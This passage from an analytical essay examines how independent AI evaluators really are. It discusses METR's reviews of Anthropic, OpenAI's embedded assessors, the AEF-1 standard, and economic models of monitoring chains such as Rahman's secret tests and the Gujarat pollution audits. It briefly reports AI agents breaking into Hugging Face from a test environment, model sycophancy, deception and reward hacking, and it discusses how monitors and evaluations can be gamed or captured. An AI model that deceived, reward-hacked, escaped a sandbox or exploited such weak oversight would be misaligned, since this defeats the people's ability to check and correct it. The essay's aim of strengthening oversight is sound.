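| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |

An error of 10 points is plausible for Chatbot Arena scores. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points, and four other models ranked between them. If scores had errors of 10 points, a gap at least that wide would appear in nearly a quarter of such trials. A 15-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning only about 52% of votes, which few users would notice, but it can move a model up several places in the ranking.

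The versions do differ in practice, which is LMArena's best argument. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10, the highest-scoring of ten versions will on average score 21.8 points above the typical one. Half of that gap is real improvement and half is luck. LMArena could remove the luck by discarding the private votes and scoring the chosen version on new ones. This would not help if the developer had tuned the model to voters' tastes, as Meta had.

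### Which internal remedies would help?

If a test team reported to the board, executives couldn't filter out its bad results. Under professional standards for internal auditors, a company's board should approve the chief auditor's budget, appointment and removal. If the same applied to the head of a test team, an executive with a release date to meet couldn't dismiss that person without the board's approval. The two OpenAI employees sent their warnings to executives, and it isn't public whether any director saw the warnings. But directors also want the company to succeed, and they need enough technical knowledge to recognise a serious warning.

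A separate budget protects a team's staff and computing power from product managers, but it doesn't give the team more time. A company could also set a minimum testing period that starts when the team receives the final version of the model, and pay test staff in cash instead of shares.

Pre-registered thresholds make it harder for a company to change its criteria after seeing the results, because it writes down before testing which result would block a release, how many runs it will do and who may change the rule. OpenAI's framework has thresholds, but it also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Publishing every change with its reasons would at least make such an exception visible. Thresholds can't catch a fault that nobody measures, as happened with GPT-4o's sycophancy, so a company also needs a rule for acting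 on testers' unease about a model.

Disclosing all runs addresses the best-of-ten problem, since readers who know about the other nine can discount the best score. Disclosure matters just as much in tests for dangerous abilities, where a company prefers a low score. The lowest of ten equally valid results would be about 15 points too low, making the model look safer than it is. Developers who may worry that a full list reveals unreleased products could publish it when the model comes out. Readers would still have to trust that the list was complete, since nobody can check that without access to the company's logs.

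## How independent are outside evaluators?

An outside evaluator could check a company's logs only if the company lets it in. The company can decide which logs it shows, which people it admits and what they may publish. An evaluator that takes no money from the company can therefore still depend on it for access and for permission to publish. The table divides independence into six parts that a reader could check.

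| Part of independence | What to check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Who funds the evaluator, and who could stop | It avoids findings that would upset a funder |
| Access | Who decides which models, records and employees it sees | The faults lie in the parts it never saw |
| Choice of staff | Whether the developer can reject individual evaluators | The developer keeps out its toughest critics |
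| Control of the text | Who can remove or delay information | Bad news reaches the public late, vaguely or not at all |
| Future work | Who decides whether the evaluator comes back | It softens this report to get the next invitation |
| Personal ties | Evaluators' past jobs, job offers, shares, relatives and friends | One of them gains from a kind verdict |

Contracts, funding and job histories are useful for judging an evaluator's independence because they leave records, whereas nobody can observe an evaluator softening a sentence. A concern raised by those records doesn't prove that a report is biased.

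### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed parts of them at least three times in 2026 and found fault each time. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the claim but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, because a survey of employees who used the model was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone, but other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

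METR reviewed both the original report and Anthropic's planned corrections, and told readers to rely on its review of the original. That was a good decision, because otherwise a company could erase a criticism by fixing the text before anyone else read it.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. According to the investment platform Webull, the rating went from "very low" to "low", partly because of uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report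 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Only someone with access to the private version could have known that. Publishing it is also rather awkward for an evaluator, because the company decides whether to invite them back.

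### The November assessment

For its assessment of 5 November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

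METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), which it used mostly to analyse data. METR's website says AI companies have provided tokens for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Free tokens are a much weaker tie than a fee, but an organisation that uses them in its everyday work would have to replace them if the relationship ended.

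METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

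A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in its private report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

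I see no way to defend the public wording as the more informative one.

METR's margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, but only a result on one side of the threshold between them had consequences for Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed the acceleration threshold. Anthropic had just told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

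### What the redactions removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. It let METR publish the main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described other redactions where they occurred in the text. Some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

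Earlier redactions had mattered less. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the published report left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. In reply to a question on LessWrong, Sato said the omissions did not affect the conclusions. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and each developer approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

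The verdict on Anthropic therefore looks independent, but outsiders can't properly check it. This is a serious loss because, as METR itself said, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another competent team might read it differently. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, since rivals would want to know how it speeds up its research, but Anthropic also decided whether that reason applied to each passage. It could let a second outside reader see the full text and confirm that every cut removed a real secret, without revealing anything to competitors.

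A company can also shape a report without redacting it, because an evaluator that works from the company's own data can miss whatever the company leaves out. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR said that its own practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot with four embedded evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The agreements and the extracts quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that their assignments differ a lot.

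| Assessor | What it is to examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is planned |
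| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site; one public report |

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its work should help OpenAI find faults during training, but Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since the main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

Apollo Research has more freedom to publish. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights to explain "meta-transparency" rights.

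Conversations with employees have stricter rules. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could report this if OpenAI confirmed it or if the logs showed a gap. Otherwise, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions. The rule keeps rumors out of a public report, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of anything that only its employees know.

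### Who checks OpenAI's own tests?

Transluce's assignment is the closest of the four to auditing an evaluator. OpenAI's test team runs alignment evaluations on models after their main training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating). Transluce will examine how well these evaluations detect such behaviour. If they miss most of it, a clean result in OpenAI's release documents is very weak evidence that a model doesn't behave this way.

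Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning. They may read selected evaluations, documents from safety cases and a large number of transcripts from past training and test runs. They may also run some of their own tests.

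A hypothetical example shows why the transcripts are useful. Suppose OpenAI has 100,000 of them, and its evaluation correctly flags 200 as deceptive. Transluce reads 1,000 of the rest, chosen at random, and finds three more deceptive ones. That suggests there are about 300 among all the unflagged transcripts, so the evaluation caught about 200 out of 500, or 40%. Because the estimate is based on only three transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught is wide, from about 19% to 76%. Even if Transluce found none, the evaluation could still have missed up to about 300, more than it caught.

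The calculation fails if OpenAI picks the 1,000 transcripts, because the result would then apply only to those. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers would at least learn if OpenAI refused a random sample.

On money, the terms are good. Transluce and its staff take no payment, and OpenAI covers only computing costs, devices and a place to work. The other terms give OpenAI more control:

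- OpenAI must approve each embedded member of staff, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

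Security screening is reasonable for people who will read a company's secrets, but "conflict of interest" is vague enough that a company could use it to reject a past critic. This would be harder if OpenAI published how many people it rejected and the general reason for each.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, not from a product on sale. If Transluce found that an evaluation worked on released models but failed on the newest internal one, it could publish only the result for the released models.

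The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. A bad result would therefore reach the committee without going through the executives who want to release the model. The committee may not act on it, though, and the public may never find out.

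### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Later that month, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted from evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document covered safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and public release, and whether training methods reward deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before evaluators published them.

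There are good reasons to want evaluators inside AI companies early in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all of its internal use, or how the company responds to a warning.

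Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee would need courage to raise a safety concern this way, especially weeks after OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been METR's technical contact.

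OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

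Some limits are sensible, because Slack contains personal messages and plans unrelated to safety, and every extra reader is another person a spy could target. But Altman presumably knew this when he made the promise, and these reasons justify rules on what evaluators may copy or publish more than a list of approved colleagues. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its obligations under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, and did not mention the earlier pledge.

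By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much access Apollo would get. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He said the company was disappointed by what it saw as an attempt to influence its decisions during ongoing talks. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the claims Apollo was meant to test. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

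Chen's word "initial" suggests that Apollo's access may expand. If it doesn't, Apollo could not honestly answer three of its four questions, which concern OpenAI's evaluations, its internal use of models and its ability to detect their reasoning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that without the necessary access, such evaluations "may not amount to much". Apollo was at least free to complain, whereas an evaluator barred from discussing its terms would have had to either leave or publish a report that looked more thorough than it was.

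### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also tried to set rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes a standard called AEF-1. The standard lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and ends with a checklist. METR has filled in the checklist for its own reports, and Transluce will use the standard to describe its pilot.

Its Section 2.2 requires that the developer did not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly, and includes questions about particular kinds. The third item covers shares held by a competitor of the developer, and the fifth is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

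After the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman wrote a post about the forum's ties to the AI industry, people involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1 in response. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest and leaves obvious loopholes.

Bak-Coleman's best example is the word "simultaneously" in the checklist's employment question, which lets an evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one person on METR's assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, though the checklist recorded "no". He also found that a contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently left OpenAI,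 and that the checklist didn't mention it.

These two cases aren't equally bad. For the job talks, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures, so METR had told its readers, as the general duty in section 2.4 requires. The narrow question produced a misleading "no", but anyone who read the disclosures could correct it. In the other case, the checklist gave readers nothing to correct it with. (OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among the rules for its pilot, which could deal with job offers if the periods are long enough.)

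Section 2.2 mentions only the developer under evaluation, not its competitors, so OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, or the reverse, without breaking it. Goodfire, for example, has had ties to both companies. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI has now taken it on as an assessor. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not rule it out as an assessor. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Guidelines from two American heart associations offer a middle way between disclosure and exclusion, letting an expert with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

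Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister holds shares in the developer, and says no specific question on the checklist would reveal this. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers it, but the evaluator must recognise the conflict and volunteer it. Checklists include specific questions because people are bad at noticing their own conflicts.

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on grants from a foundation whose founder owns a large stake in that developer. Section 2.2 doesn't cover this, because the founder isn't the developer. Bak-Coleman wants donors' stakes disclosed, and it is hard to see a good argument against that. Banning such grants would be much more drastic and might leave few organisations able to do evaluations.

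Disclosure rules cannot remove another conflict on his list, the hope of future access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its report on OpenAI while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it next time. Assigning evaluators at random would weaken the incentive to report favorably.

Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 makes evaluations that developers have captured look independent. METR's record doesn't fit that description well. It said publicly in May, October and November that Anthropic's evidence or wording fell short, and Anthropic kept giving it access. Apollo is now criticising OpenAI in the middle of a pilot. These examples don't show what evaluators chose to leave out, but they are decent evidence that evaluators haven't kept quiet in exchange for access. The loopholes Bak-Coleman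 identifies are still real, and a few more questions on the checklist would close most of them.

### Audit cards and access levels

Readers of an evaluation need to know the conditions the evaluators worked under, as well as their conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard summary to accompany every evaluation. The summary would state who the evaluators are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result. Most of the existing evaluation reports the paper examined left out important details such as conflicts of interest and the level of access.

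Much of this information about METR and Transluce is already public, but it is scattered across blog posts, news reports and a critic's footnotes. A card would put "no access to Slack" or "no results on internal models" beside the conclusion, where a journalist or an official would see it. It would also show a refusal to answer as an empty box.

Defined access levels would let readers compare evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Charnock and colleagues, proposes three. At the lowest level, evaluators can prompt a model and read its replies but get little other information. At the middle level, they get partial access to the model's workings and substantial information about it. At the highest level, they get full access to the model and comprehensive information about it.

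A single number for an evaluator's access can mislead. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal data but had limited access to unreleased models, while Transluce will be able to test an internal model but read only selected evaluations. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters, and a card should report all three. Such a scale would have defined "employee-like access" in September and left OpenAI and Apollo with less to dispute in December.

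## Does every auditor need another auditor?

A card that lists an evaluator's access and conflicts of interest helps only if it is accurate, so somebody has to check it. Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" could do that, but then somebody would have to check that auditor too. If every auditor needs another, the chain of checks never ends, a problem philosophers call an infinite regress.

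Any real chain of auditors ends with someone whom nobody checks. If that person cares only about money and effort, they will approve everything without looking. The checker below can then do the same without being caught, and so on down to the rater or test team at the bottom. This is a bigger obstacle than cost. If each layer repeats a fifth of the work of the layer below, the first check adds 20% to the original cost, the second 4% and the third 0.8%, so even an endless chain would add only 25%.

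### Guards who watch one another

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) suggested that guards can watch each other in a circle, so that each new guard doesn't require another. For example, guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Every guard is then watched without a fourth guard.

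Suppose guard 1 steals from the treasure. Guard 2 should report the theft, and if guard 2 keeps quiet, guard 3 should report guard 2. If guard 3 also keeps quiet, the job of reporting guard 3 falls to guard 1, the thief. So the circle works only if the threat of being reported by guard 3 keeps guard 2 honest. Hurwicz explicitly assumes that watching produces honest behaviour, but this assumes away much of the problem.

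He also suggested other ways to end the chain. Some people enforce rules because they believe in them, and a society can try to make them its judges. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corruption. Ambition can also help, as in his example of an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests and advanced their own careers.

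Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, concludes that "no one" guards the guardians if they have no ethical motives, rewards and punishments are limited, and any two neighbours in the chain can strike a corrupt deal. In a made-up example, guard 2 can report guard 1 for theft, which would cost guard 1 $100 and earn guard 2 a $60 reward. If guard 1 pays guard 2 $80 to stay silent, both come out ahead. A reward above $100 would prevent that deal, but it would also give guard 2 a reason to invent thefts, and guard 3 would then have to catch the false reports.

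Outside evaluators could form a circle by reviewing one another's reports. This would be cheap, and many of them care about the result, a motive that Strulovici's model rules out. But the field is small, and an evaluator who expects a review from a colleague next month may go easy on that colleague today. Even without that incentive, two AI judges that share a bias toward bullet points will approve each other's resulting mistakes.

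### Testing the monitor in secret

Rahman proposed a different solution in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012). In the paper's example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

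So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

Rahman's fuller example has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally, and secretly, asks him to shirk. Robinson doesn't know which instruction Friday got, and earns money only if his report matches it. If 90% of the instructions are to work, and checking costs Robinson a dollar's worth of effort, the owner pays him $1.11 (1/0.9) for a correct report of "worked" and $10 (1/0.1) for a correct report of "shirked".

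| What Robinson does | Average pay | Pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "worked" | 0.9 × $1.11 = $1 | $1 |
| Always says "shirked" | 0.1 × $10 = $1 | $1 |
| Checks and tells the truth | $2 | $1 |

The three choices tie, so any increase in the payments makes checking the best one. If the payments rise by 10%, guessing earns $1.10, while checking earns $2.20 minus $1 for the effort, or $1.20.

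The example also explains why perfect behaviour can't last. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report "worked" without looking and still be paid. Friday would then have no reason to work. The owner can get close to perfect behaviour but has to keep asking Friday to shirk occasionally, and the payment for catching him rises as the shirking becomes rarer. It is $100 if Friday is asked to shirk 1% of the time, and $1,000 at 0.1%.

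The same weights are useful for scoring AI judges. In the Singapore study, where about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a correct approval would earn 1/0.925, or $1.08, and a correct rejection 1/0.075, or $13.33. A perfect judge would then earn $2 on average, while approving everything or rejecting everything would earn $1. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid would earn $1.21, only 21 cents more than if it had approved everything.

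Secret tests are common outside economics. Rahman describes airport security staff who see false images of bombs on their screens, and police officers who find "lost" wallets planted by their own department. Gold items, which have known answers, test raters in the same way. To test an outside evaluator, an overseer could include a model deliberately trained to have a fault and see whether the evaluator finds it. This need not do any harm. The test would show whether evaluators look carefully for the kinds of faults that somebody knows how to plant, but it would be weaker evidence of whether they would find faults nobody has thought of.

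Rahman acknowledges that this scheme is vulnerable to collusion, because Friday can tell Robinson what the owner asked him to do. A developer that plants a fault in its own model could likewise tip off a friendly evaluator. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to plant the fault and pay the evaluator for finding it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factory audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false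 reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. They put 233 of these under the new system at random and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

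- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
- Auditors got their money from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old system paid 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than an honest audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
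- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

If the checks fall independently, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of at least one re-check.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, a form of air pollution, those auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also bunched suspiciously just below the limit. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of it:

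| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the difference, because the auditors were the same.

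The plants also polluted less under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, says that plants cut air and water pollutants by 28%, which hides this difference. Part of the gap between the two systems also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old one. If the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, the effect shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations.

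The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because mainly the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The regulator rarely cut off electricity to plants slightly over the limit and reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Honest reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mostly where the regulator was ready to act on them.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial doesn't settle this question, because the first three parts were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts need one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. Random assignment at the old fee would leave auditors without enough money to do the work.

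Pay for accuracy started later than the other three parts of the new system, which gives a hint about its effect. When it began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system and didn't change under the old one. But no group of plants had the other three parts without pay for accuracy in the second year, so something else may have contributed to the rise.

Gujarat then adopted only some of the parts. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. By 2019 it still had no independent re-checks on site, and officials only read through the audit reports. Nobody has shown that this cheaper version works. The trial tested all the parts together, so it isn't evidence for random assignment alone.

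In the trial, nobody checked the engineering colleges that re-checked the auditors' work, but the colleges never audited plants of this type and so had no clients to please. The arrangement lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that re-checkers and auditors might start to collude over a longer period.

### Financial auditors after Enron

The auditing of company accounts has a much longer record. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 revealed that its auditors had "turned a blind eye" to dubious accounting, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write in *Making environmental audits honest*. In 2002 the US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which put the auditors of public companies under a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board can inspect, investigate and fine them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors,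 and Congress did not require them to change auditors regularly, though three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had supported such a requirement.

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes the results. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. A lack of evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Inspectors choose mostly risky audits, as Ho and Flook (2026) explain in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The table combines their figures for the four largest firms with earlier ones from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

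| Year of inspection | Big Four audits without enough evidence |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The drop from 20% to 8% in 2025 could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors. Even with no improvement in the audits, the same drop would have occurred if inspectors had reported only two of every five faults they would have reported a year earlier.

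George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is suspicious of the PCAOB itself. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), he points out that the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. EY improved the most, from 28% to 5%, and its report finished the approval process two months after the first two. The PCAOB's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. Kramer had Claude calculate the odds that EY's improvement was luck, which came to 1 in 6,000, and then checked the answer himself.

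That rules out luck but doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer's trend line also starts in 2022, a bad year, and 8% is less astonishing next to the 12% of 2020. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, improved too, although about a third of their inspected audits still fell short. But the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and its fines halved, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Kramer admits he is speculating. The draft reports and the firms' objections are secret by law, so outsiders can't see whether anyone removed a finding.

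An independent team could settle much of this by inspecting a random sample of audits from 2024 and 2025 without knowing what the PCAOB had found. However, Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* says that the PCAOB's new board plans to look at each firm's overall system of quality control instead of faults in particular audits. This might reveal the causes of bad audits, but it would make the 2025 figures harder to compare with later ones.

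### When the borrower pays for the rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and usually the borrower pays them. In their review of such markets, Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this arrangement affects ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

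Neither study was an experiment, but Griffin and Tang's result is useful for AI companies because it suggests that people inside the agency already had the knowledge needed for an accurate rating. A second opinion, like that of OpenAI's expert testers on GPT-4o, is of limited use if the people trying to make a sale can ignore it.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge borrowers upfront. This makes it harder for a borrower to pay only for a rating it likes, but the borrower still chooses the agency.

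### What carries over to AI

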